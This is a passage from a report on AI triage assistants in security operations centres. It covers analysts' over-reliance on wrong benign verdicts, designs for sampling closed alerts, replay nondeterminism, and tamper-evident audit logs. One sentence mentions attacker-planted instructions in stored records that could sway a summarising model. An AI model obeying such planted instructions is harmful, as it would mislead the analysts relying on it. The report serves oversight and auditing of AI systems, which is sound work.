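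The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations help. Many wanted the model's reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answers. But one analyst warned that the citations are not always reliable, and an engineer said that a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments on other tasks in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone. A link to the relevant log entry is therefore likely to help analysts more than additional reasoning.

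These are perceptions, and the interviews provide no error rates. Interviewees may have exaggerated how carefully they check. Thurner and colleagues also chose the five risks, so over-reliance might not have come first if practitioners had written the list themselves.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

An experiment must include mistakes to measure whether reviewers catch them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes one that did, with 167 professional security analysts and an agent that Microsoft sells for sorting suspicious emails that employees report. Bono works for Microsoft.

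Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or not. One group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons, while a control group worked without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created mistakes by reversing its verdict and attaching reasons from a similar email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the reasons the agent had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every set of 25 contained one phishing email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

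| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly labeled malicious | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly labeled not malicious | Called it not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labeled malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing, wrongly labeled not malicious | Called it not malicious | 46% | 17% |

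A false "not malicious" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a phishing email. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. The paper's abstract includes only the more reassuring finding, that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

Analysts who saw the agent's false verdicts caught 54% of the phishing emails that automatic closing would have let through. Bono nevertheless concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already closes those emails itself. Bono says that an agent that recognizes 80% of phishing emails would be close to Microsoft's internal measurements. At that level, the published rates imply that a SOC would catch about 70% of phishing emails with automatic closing and 81% if analysts also reviewed the emails the agent cleared. The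 control group caught 79%.

That extra review takes a lot of time. Analysts with the agent spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper gives this figure in seconds, but the times add up to its total for the queue only if they are minutes.) In the experiment, one in 20 of the emails labeled "not malicious" was phishing, so for each phishing email they caught, analysts would spend a little over an hour and raise about five false alarms. Some SOCs would accept that workload, but where the agent's misses are much rarer, each catch would take longer and few SOCs could spare the time.

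The experiment probably doesn't fully isolate the effect of the verdict. Analysts with the agent saw the emails it had labeled malicious first, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the first group but without verdicts. It would have been a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report how often that group missed the planted phishing emails. The analysts also knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The experiment is still the best evidence on how security professionals respond to a wrong benign verdict. It is also a reason for caution about the Florida field study, in which Banstola and colleagues found that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts.

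### Novices, confident wording and styles of explanation

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested people who were not security analysts. At CSIRO, 34 participants judged emails with help from Llama2-7B, and 24 judged records of network traffic with help from GPT-4. Both models are now very dated. With the models' help, participants had higher recall than when they worked alone, at 94% rather than 91% for phishing and 75% rather than 59% for intrusions, and their precision was four to six percentage points higher.

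The model's advice helped participants more often than it hurt them. They corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases and abandoned a right answer after bad advice in eight. In another 14 cases, they kept a wrong answer even though the model had given them the right one. Five of the eight harmful changes were among only 48 judgments of network traffic, the task more like alert triage. In the phishing task, confident wording made the odds of participants following the model's advice almost five times as high.

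Each participant judged only three emails or two traffic records per condition. They first judged the traffic on their own, so practice may explain part of that improvement.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of presenting a recommendation. Rajhans works at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts:

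| What accompanied the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence display, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

An explanation of the third kind might state that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a threat list, which gives the analyst something specific to check. Participants read the prose quickly, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. This supports the engineer's worry about persuasive reasoning, but the paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for novices or report how participants did when the recommendation was wrong. Every participant had a recommendation, so the study can't show whether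 any of these displays is better than having no assistant.

### Better average results don't show that review works

The larger trials of security assistants measured whether people do better work with a tool that is usually helpful, rather than whether they catch its mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports Microsoft's test of its own chat assistant on two staged incidents. The 147 professionals scored 7% higher on multiple-choice questions with the assistant (9.74 points out of 15, compared with 9.07) and worked about 23% faster at equal accuracy. The 149 novices scored 35% higher and worked 26% faster. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), a later Microsoft study, found similar gains among IT administrators, but on troubleshooting and managing devices instead of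 alerts.

Edelman and colleagues planted no errors in the assistant's output. Participants also wrote incident summaries, and the professionals who used the assistant included an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 for those without it. A language model graded the summaries without instructions to look for unsupported claims. A summary that copied an invented detail from the assistant would have lost no points in the count of key facts.

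The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) has a similar gap. It tested Dropzone AI's product on 148 people in security roles, who investigated two simulated alerts with or without it. The product's users were 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. In its summary, the Alliance also claims 22–29% higher accuracy, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives smaller differences. Accuracy there was 97% with the product and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second.

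The study covered only escalated alerts in which participants had to validate a malicious finding, so it couldn't test whether they would notice an alert that had been wrongly closed. Participants were about equally confident with and without the product. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that they weren't over-relying on it, but people can accept a wrong answer without feeling more confident than usual.

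#### Editing a draft that contains errors

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google, comes closer to testing review because its model often made mistakes. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now a dated model, summarize 50 closed incidents. Across 211 comparisons with human-written summaries, Google's security analysts complained of missing details in 35% of the model's summaries and factual errors in 42%.

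Analysts then edited 75 of the model's drafts and reported correcting at least minor factual errors in 44 of them. Human review therefore caught many errors, but Kramer and colleagues did not count how many remained. Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons, but a reader may prefer a clear, detailed summary that still has a mistake in it.

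Checking the drafts also took effort. One analyst said that when the model invented things, fixing the draft took longer than writing from scratch. Another valued writing summaries as a chance to check that the investigation had followed every lead. If a model writes the draft, the analyst may skip that final check.

#### Nobody has tested a normal shift

None of these experiments tested triage under a real SOC workload. Bono paid analysts partly for speed, but they judged only 25 emails. The Alliance describes its study as a test of simulated fatigue, although each participant investigated just two alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a 40-person experiment with high alert volume as future work. Thurner and colleagues also call for an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure.

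*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, gives a rough indication of what such an experiment might find. The experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice. The rate would be higher if it covered only the assessments where the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. An analyst either closes an alert or escalates it, so a triage error can't vary in size this way, and it is hard to tell what time pressure would do in a SOC.

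### Why reviewing escalated alerts can't reveal missed attacks

Many SOCs have people review only the alerts that the assistant escalates, but every attack it misses is among the alerts it closes. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, about 9% of the assistant's escalations came from attacks. Analysts reviewing those escalations would find the same 9% whether the assistant had closed alerts from two other attacks or 200.

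This can make an assistant seem to improve when it is getting worse. Suppose an update makes it close more borderline alerts, including some from real attacks. Analysts then see fewer false alarms, precision rises and the queue gets shorter, but the assistant misses more attacks.

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err on the side of escalating. This means people review some attacks that would otherwise have been closed, but it also increases alert fatigue.

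### How many closed alerts must a SOC check?

A random sample of closed alerts can reveal any kind of missed attack, but the sample has to be very large when missed attacks are rare. If a share p of closed alerts comes from attacks, the chance that a random sample of n alerts contains at least one is:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that one closed alert in 4,000 is an attack. A random sample would need about 12,000 closed alerts to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack, because the chance that n alerts include none, (1 − 1/4,000)ⁿ, must be no more than 0.05. Dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the same sample size. At ten minutes per alert, the check would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst.

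| Closed alerts checked | Chance of including at least one attack |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 22% |
| 4,000 | 63% |
| 12,000 | 95% |

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every attack in the sample. If they missed 17% of attacks, as Bono's analysts did without the agent, the SOC would need to check about 14,400 alerts. If they missed 46%, as analysts who saw a false verdict did, it would need to check about 22,000. Reviewers should therefore judge each sampled alert before seeing the assistant's verdict.

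Finding no attacks in a small sample of closed alerts is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. If a sample of 500 contains none, the SOC can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 167. Even with a sample of 12,000, finding three attacks would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1,400 to one in 19,000.

Random samples are still useful for finding more common mistakes, such as skipped searches or claims without a source. These may appear in one closed case out of 20, and at that rate a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Kramer and colleagues suggest continuous checks of this kind for incident summaries, including some that people wrote without AI. Those would give a SOC a baseline, since analysts also make mistakes.

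### Other ways to review

| Review design | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of closed alerts | Any kind of wrong closure, if it is common enough | Rare missed attacks | Thousands of checks |
| Sample weighted toward risky alert types | Missed attacks of the types the SOC worries about | Attacks in types it considers safe | Fewer checks, plus work to define the risk |
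| Planted test attacks | Whether the assistant and its reviewers catch known attacks | Attacks unlike the planted ones | Building realistic tests and keeping them secret |
| Second independent investigation | Searches and explanations that the first investigation missed | Attacks that left no evidence in the available logs | At least twice the work on each alert covered |
| Judging the evidence before seeing the verdict | Cases where the reviewer and the assistant disagree | Anything absent from the evidence the reviewer gets | Slower review and probably more false alarms |

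#### Weighted samples

Suppose that a SOC has closed 40,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks, and that eight of those ten are among 4,000 alerts of a few risky types. One in 500 of the risky alerts is a missed attack, so about 1,500 random checks within that group would give a 95% chance of finding one. That is an eighth of the checks the SOC would need if it sampled from all closed alerts, but the saving depends on having guessed correctly where the attacks were. The SOC should keep checking some of the other 36,000 alerts in case the guess was wrong. It also can't apply the rate it finds in the risky group to all closed alerts.

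The assistant's trace can help show which closures are more likely to be wrong. In the ALERT-BENCH results of Tsegai and colleagues, closures were wrong about twice as often when the assistant had found no records as when it had found some. A SOC would probably find more mistakes per hour by checking closures that followed empty searches, although nobody seems to have tested this in practice.

#### Planted test attacks

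A SOC can plant an attack in two ways. It can have a security tester imitate an intruder, which tests the detection rules, the assistant and the analysts together. If the attack goes unnoticed, the trace should help the SOC find which of them failed. It can also take a known malicious alert and give the reviewer a false benign verdict with plausible reasons, as Bono did with emails. This tests only the reviewer, but it does so directly and needs far fewer cases than a random sample. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar ones.

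Planted attacks test only whether reviewers catch similar attacks. Reviewers may catch every password attack and still miss an intruder who uses a legitimate administrator's account. The results also can't be used to estimate how many alerts about real attacks the assistant has closed. Analysts who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so occasional unannounced tests would be more informative than an annual exercise. If the SOC uses a live malicious alert, someone who knows the alert is malicious has to handle the threat whatever the reviewer decides.

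#### A second independent investigation

Some practitioners already require two people to approve a new playbook and would extend this rule to an assistant's output. A second person who only reads the first report is likely to miss whatever it leaves out. In an independent investigation, the second person starts again from the alert, runs their own searches, and compares results at the end.

If two analysts each missed 17% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only about 3% of attacks would get past both. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the same deceptive email or missing log can mislead both analysts. A second model may be cheaper than a second analyst, but it can be misled in the same way, and AIDA's Judge never reversed a wrong closure in its main test. Because a full second investigation is expensive, it makes most sense for a sample of closed alerts or for systems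 where an intrusion would be especially damaging.

#### Evidence before the verdict

*Trusting the Tool* cites research from outside security which found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In a SOC, the software could show the alert and the raw search results, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the assistant's verdict and reasons. The reviewer might still abandon a correct judgment after seeing the verdict, as the pathology experts sometimes did after making their own estimates. The software should therefore save the first decision and send disagreements to another analyst instead of letting the reviewer quietly switch.

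The analysts in Bono's control group, who did not see the agent's verdicts, missed far fewer of the phishing emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. But they also called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for the analysts who saw the agent's correct verdicts. A SOC that hid the verdict on every alert could lose much of the time that the assistant was meant to save. It could instead hide the verdict only on the closed alerts it samples, where the review is mainly meant to find attacks that the assistant missed.

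## What must be recorded to reconstruct a recommendation later?

A SOC may need to explain why it closed an alert months earlier, because someone finds an intruder on the computer or a customer asks. By then the analyst may have left and the SOC may have replaced the model. Someone who wasn't there can still learn a lot about the decision if the SOC saved the right records at the time.

Someone reconstructing a recommendation may want to see what the assistant received and recommended, run it again, or explain why it reached its verdict. Good records can show the input and the recommendation. They also make it possible to run the assistant again, though the result may differ. They can only partly explain the verdict.

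### Seeing, replaying and explaining

To see what happened, an investigator needs the assistant's trace and the analyst's decision. The order of events matters because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues, harm comes from a sequence of actions rather than a single one.

Tsegai and colleagues found that stored traces can be complete enough to reconstruct decisions. They recovered the decisions in 6,235 ALERT-BENCH investigations from the saved transcripts alone, and the totals matched the original scores for all five strategies. A second program that shared no code with the one they used gave the same results for whether each investigation had retrieved any records. But the researchers had designed the test environment to save this information, and a SOC's logs may be less complete.

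Replay means running the assistant again on the stored inputs of a past investigation. It requires the exact model, settings and instructions as well as the trace. The replay software should answer the model's tool calls with the stored results, because a live search would return today's evidence. If the model requests a search that it didn't run the first time, there is no stored result, so the software should stop and mark where the two runs diverged.

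Explaining the verdict is harder because a model's explanation can leave out what influenced it. Asking the model later doesn't solve this. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested language models on deciding whether programs were malicious, and saved their verdicts but not their justifications. Choi had to query the models again to study the justifications, and describes the new texts as "separate responses to the same input".

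An investigator can learn more about the cause by replaying the case with and without a suspect piece of evidence, such as a colleague's comment. This can show that the comment tends to change the verdict, but not that it did so in the original run.

Choi also tested a design in which the last step has an exact explanation. The model makes a list of claims about the program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and ordinary software calculates the verdict:

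score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model assigns severity 3 to suspicious use of system functions (2.2 × 1.0), severity 4 to a network address (1.0 × 1.25) and severity 2 to a trusted signature (−1.5 × 0.75). The score is 2.325, below the threshold of 3.025 that Choi used for the model GLM-5.2, so the verdict is benign. Without the trusted signature, the score would be 3.45 and the verdict "suspicious". An investigator can therefore tell that the signature changed the verdict, but not why the model gave it severity 2.

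This design made verdicts less accurate. All six models in Choi's main comparison did better, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points, when they gave a verdict directly. A better formula might narrow the gap, but few SOCs would accept such a loss of accuracy for an explanation of only the last step.

### The parts of the record

| Part of the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The original alert, with the rule's text and version | What set off the investigation, and what did the rule look for at the time? |
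| The model's exact version and settings | Which model produced the recommendation, and how did it run? |
| The full text sent to the model at each step, including the system prompt | What information and instructions did the model have? |
| The versions and settings of the tools | What could the assistant search, and did the software shorten the results? |
| Each query, with its time range | Where did the assistant look, and for what period? |
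| Each raw response, including empty and failed ones | What did each search return? |
| The time of each lookup and the dates of the intelligence | How current was the evidence? |
| The draft verdict, reasons and proposed action | What did the assistant recommend? |
| The analyst's edits, with the analyst's identity and the time | Who changed the draft, how and when? |
| The final decision and any action that followed | What did the SOC do about the alert? |

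The text sent to the model needs its own entry because an investigator can't always reconstruct it from the search results. In AIDA, for example, the Strategist receives the newest result in full but only summaries of earlier ones, and the ledger holds shortened versions of the raw responses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends adding a record each time software condenses the model's context, listing which identifiers and instructions the software kept or dropped and pointing to the full transcript.

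The record also has to distinguish a search that failed from one that found nothing. For each run, the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built saves how many queries the model planned, how many ran without error and how many returned rows. If the model planned five queries, of which four ran without error and two returned rows, then one query failed and two found nothing. These totals don't identify which query failed, so the record also needs a status for each query's response.

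Keeping both the assistant's draft and the filed report makes the analyst's changes visible. Banstola and colleagues needed both versions to discover that analysts had deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty on 26 tickets. The drafts were in the assistant's logs and the filed reports were in the ticketing system, so the researchers had to match them ticket by ticket. Analysts sometimes restart a ticket in a new thread, so a record should also identify the run that the analyst relied on.

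Timestamps show when an analyst closed a ticket, but not how carefully the analyst reviewed it. In the same study, the time from loading a ticket to closing it ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, including interruptions. The reason for the decision is more useful to a later investigator than the timestamps. If the analyst closed an alert because of something a colleague said, the analyst has to write that down, since it won't be in any log.

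### A record for the suspected command server

The SteamCleanup alert from November 2025 is a good test of these fields because Banstola and colleagues published much of the agent's trace. For each part of the record, the table shows what they published and what an investigator would lose if it were missing.

| Part of the record | What the paper contains | What an investigator would lose without it |
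|---|---|---|
| Alert and rule | The alert text, with a first sighting at 19:22:11 UTC on November 19, and the signature's name but not its version | Whether the rule matched the domain, the address or the content of the traffic |
| Model, prompt and tools | The model family (gpt-oss), and a prompt that is probably not the one used | The ability to replay the run, or to check whether the agent followed its instructions |
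| Queries and time ranges | Short descriptions of the searches, without exact queries or time ranges | Whether the agent examined minutes or hours of traffic |
| Raw responses | One row each from Splunk and Sentinel, and short results from the other tools | The port mismatch between the alert and the Splunk row, and the number of connections |
| Lookup time and age of intelligence | 17 of 95 detections for the domain and none of 95 for the IP address, without dates | Whether the detections were recent |
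| Draft recommendation | A verdict of "likely compromised", with advice to contain the device and block the domain and IP address | Which judgments came from the assistant and which from the analyst |
| Analyst's edits, identity and time | Nothing | Who reviewed the draft, and whether they noticed the weak evidence for beaconing |
| Final decision and action | Nothing | Whether anyone contained the device |

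The published trace is an abridged, anonymized illustration. Banstola and colleagues say that their system logs every tool interaction, so the SOC's own record is probably more complete. The gaps still matter to anyone who has only a case report like this one.

The agent's report describes "repeated outbound TLS sessions", which someone with only the report could not verify. With all the rows, an investigator could count the sessions and check whether they were regular enough to suggest beaconing.

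Time zones could also mislead an investigator. The alert is in UTC and the DHCP entry is in Eastern time, while the Splunk and Sentinel rows have no time zone. If those two rows are in UTC, all the events happened within four minutes. If they are in Eastern time, the connections came five hours after the alert. A record should keep each time exactly as the source supplied it, with its zone, and add the UTC equivalent.

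A complete entry for one search could be short. For example (the times are invented), it might state that at 20:31:07 UTC the assistant searched Sentinel's CommonSecurityLog for connections to 100.25.116.109 between 18:22 and 20:22 UTC, and that the search succeeded and returned one row. The entry would also include that row in full.

### Why links and repeat lookups are not enough

Many case reports link to a search instead of including its results. Once the SIEM deletes the logs, the search may run without an error but return nothing, which could make it seem that the assistant invented its evidence. A repeated search can also return more than the original did, because some logs arrive late.

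In the SteamCleanup case, repeating the lookups could implicate the wrong person, because the internal address may now belong to another device and the device may have a new owner.

Reputation results also change, sometimes within weeks, so only the stored response, with its date, can show what the analyst could have known. If 40 engines flagged rt-guard.com a year later, an investigator might blame the analyst for hesitating when only 17 had flagged it at the time. If none did, the investigator might suspect the assistant of making up the 17 detections.

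Screenshots preserve some of this evidence in a form people can check quickly, but they don't replace the raw response. The university assistant's screenshots come from a second visit to each service, so they could differ from the data the model received. They also leave out anything the page didn't display.

### Why can a replay produce a different verdict?

Random sampling is the most obvious cause. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that the randomness comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model, its input, the settings and the computing environment also match, the model will choose the same tokens. They supply code that runs two copies of the small model GPT-2 and checks that both choose the same 40 tokens. Some commercial services accept a seed but don't guarantee identical results, because the provider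 may change its systems.

#### Batching and rounding

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round each result, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In one extreme example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

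When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change everything the model writes afterward, including its next search.

The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The replacements slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fastest version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

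Different hardware can have a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. With 32-bit calculations, its accuracy did not vary. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

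The models in that study are now dated, but rounding affects newer models too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that its effect on individual tokens was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Replays are therefore likely to vary most on borderline verdicts, which may also be the ones that people dispute later.

A SOC that runs its own model can largely avoid this problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem". But the SOC has to use the repeatable mode during the original investigation. If it switches the mode on only for replays, the replays will match one another but may differ from the original.

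#### Updated and withdrawn models

A SOC that uses a commercial service depends on the provider to keep the model available and unchanged. Hydari and Iqbal warn that a provider can update a model or the computing system behind it. It is unclear how often providers do this without changing the model's name, and customers can't always tell when they do. Choi used model names that did not refer to dated versions, and one service did not disclose its hardware or how it had compressed the models.

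That service also withdrew two of Choi's models, but Choi had saved the models' claims and could still calculate the original verdicts exactly and apply a revised scoring formula. A SOC can likewise save the model's complete output and the information needed to run it again. It should also request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one.

#### How often does the verdict change?

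*The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran a bug-finding agent ten times on the same code. The agent gave the same verdict in every run for 93.1% of 8,115 candidate bugs, but switched between "buggy" and "false positive" on 509. It reported only 125 to 147 bugs per run, so most of the agreement probably came from candidates that were clearly not bugs. When only one of the agent's judgments in a run supported a finding, the finding appeared in all ten runs 15.8% of the time.

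Choi repeated the malware test ten times on 60 programs at a temperature close to zero. Depending on the model and method, between 36.7% and 93.1% of the programs got the same verdict in all ten runs. Verdicts on alerts can vary as much as those on code and malware. When Eilertsen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, a fairly old model, the same logs repeatedly, its verdicts split almost evenly between benign and uncertain.

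A single replay can mislead. Suppose an assistant closed an alert, and 52 of 100 replays also close it. The assistant was then about as likely to escalate the alert as to close it, but a single replay could have made the original verdict look either well founded or plainly wrong. If all 100 replays instead escalate the alert, the record is probably incomplete or the model has changed.

### Can anyone alter the record?

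Intruders and people whose mistakes appear in a record may want to change it. Append-only storage reduces this risk by accepting new entries but not changes to old ones. A correction is a new entry, and the original stays visible.

A hash chain makes changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash:

hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

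Each row in the log stores its own hash, computed with a standard method called SHA-256, and the hash of the row before it. If someone changes the verdict in row 7, that row no longer matches its hash. If they also recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 8. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar log, with a program that checks the chain of hashes and reports the first mismatch.

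Someone with full control of the log could change a row and recalculate every hash from that row on, or delete the last few rows and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can rewrite. The SOC should make these copies often, because the newest copy doesn't protect rows added after it.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when it was logged. If a tool dropped the date from a VirusTotal result before logging it, the chain will preserve the incomplete result.

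#### Who can read the record?

Investigation records often contain personal data. The SteamCleanup trace links a named person and an email address to a device and its network traffic, and other traces may contain passwords that ended up in logs. The assistant's instructions can be sensitive too. Banstola and colleagues did not publish their full system because doing so would have provided "a map of the organization's potential security blind spots".

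In one study, only the research team could read the assistant's logs, not the analysts' managers. This protected the participants, but a SOC that needs to investigate why an alert was closed has to give someone access. It could limit access to a few people who don't triage alerts, and log each time they open a record. Analysts may write less candidly if managers use the records to rank them.

The SOC may have to erase personal data, but deleting a row would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and calculating the row's hash from the decision and a separate hash of the contents. After the retention period, the software clears the encrypted contents, keeps the row, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, so an outsider can confirm that someone made a decision, but can no longer see the evidence for it.

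The separate hash can reveal personal data if the contents are short and predictable. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value to the contents before hashing prevents this, as long as the SOC deletes that value when it deletes the contents.

Old records may also contain instructions that an attacker planted for a language model. If a SOC has another model summarize its past cases, those instructions could influence that model too.

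### How much storage does this take?

AIDA used about 34,000 tokens per alert in the main test by Tsegai and colleagues. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would need:

10,000 × 34,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.4 gigabytes a day

That adds up to about 500 gigabytes a year. The true figure could be lower, because the token count includes text that the software sent to the model more than once but the SOC only has to store once. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out any part of a search result that the software removed before sending the rest to the model. Direct-Prompt would need only about 0.2 gigabytes a day.

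Screenshots take far more space than text. At 10,000 alerts a day, five 200-kilobyte images per alert would add 10 gigabytes daily. The hash chain adds very little storage or delay. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system whose log needs about 512 bytes per event, so 20 events per alert would add 0.1 gigabytes daily. That system adds about 48 microseconds of delay per event.

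Cost is a weak reason to discard the text. Cloud storage typically costs two or three cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping a year of text would cost $10 to $15 a month, while the model calls for AIDA would cost about $1,090 a day. A SOC might pay much more to keep the records in its SIEM, since many vendors charge by volume, but it can put the full responses in cheaper storage and keep only links and hashes in the SIEM.

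### What do products and open standards capture?

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. It divides a task into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a search, with its start and end times. The standard's conventions for generative AI, still in development in 2025, had fields for the model requested, the model used, its settings, the number of tokens and tool names. Recording prompts, answers and tool results was optional, partly because they can be large and sensitive.

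A SOC that accepts the default settings may therefore be able to show when the assistant called VirusTotal, but not what VirusTotal returned. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow software but not to investigate a particular alert closure. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes this as the gap between observability, which helps engineers understand a running system, and auditability, which lets an outsider check later what the system did.

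A SOC can still keep a fuller record within the standard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes entries that a SOC can send as spans through its existing monitoring system, with links to the full contents stored elsewhere. The SOC would have to add its own fields for the rule version, the age of the intelligence and the analyst's decision.

| System | What it captures | What to add or check |
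|---|---|---|
| University of South Florida's assistant | Messages, tool calls, raw responses and screenshots, with the prompt and model for each run | Match each run to the report in the ticketing system |
| Elastic's AlertZero | A note with the verdict, confidence and reasons | Check that the search results behind the reasons stay available |
| Google's triage agent | A separate entry for each repeated investigation | Check whether each entry includes the model version and raw results |
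| OpenTelemetry's 2025 conventions | Times, model names, settings, token counts and tool names | Turn on the recording of contents, keep every trace, and add fields for the analyst's decision |

The university's assistant has the fullest published record, partly because its designers needed the data for research. Buyers of commercial products should ask to export the complete record of one closed alert and try to read it without the product. An export with only the final note would be of little use if the SOC changed vendors.

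The record should also show whether an analyst investigated the alert or only approved the assistant's proposal. In a product such as Elastic's, the analyst's name alone doesn't show this.

### Can an outsider reconstruct an old closure?

A SOC can find gaps in its records by asking someone who had no part in a case to reconstruct it:

1. Pick a closed alert at random from a period whose logs the SIEM has already deleted.
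2. Give the outsider the stored record, but no access to live systems or to the people who handled the alert.
3. Ask what set off the alert, what the assistant searched for and found, what it recommended, and who closed the alert and why.
4. Ask the outsider to point to the entry that supports each answer, and to check the hash chain against the outside copy.
5. Have a second person look for mistakes and for answers that rest on guesswork.

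A SOC has to choose the case to reconstruct at random, because staff would otherwise tend to pick a well-documented one. It should also test automatic closures separately, since they have no analyst's report to fill gaps in the record. One successful reconstruction is weak evidence. Even if outsiders reconstructed 20 out of 20 randomly chosen closures, the SOC could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of its records would fail the test.

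The outsider doesn't have to agree with the decision. A record can pass the test even if it shows that the SOC closed a real attack after a careless investigation. The test doesn't require replay either, so a record shouldn't fail because the model has been withdrawn.

The published version of the SteamCleanup case does not contain enough to reconstruct the recommendation fully. An outsider could identify the alert and most of the evidence, but not the time ranges of the searches, the age of the VirusTotal results or the person who made the final decision. If an outsider has to ask a colleague for a missing fact, such as whether students often run tunnels on the network, the SOC should add a place for analysts to record it.

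## Which records do laws and standards require, and who answers for a wrong closure?

The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems, but an ordinary triage assistant probably isn't high-risk. The rules that matter most to a SOC rarely mention AI and apply whichever tool it uses. Many organizations must report serious incidents within hours or days, and some must keep their security logs for a set period. A SOC may need the assistant's trace to meet these duties.

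### Does the EU AI Act cover alert triage?

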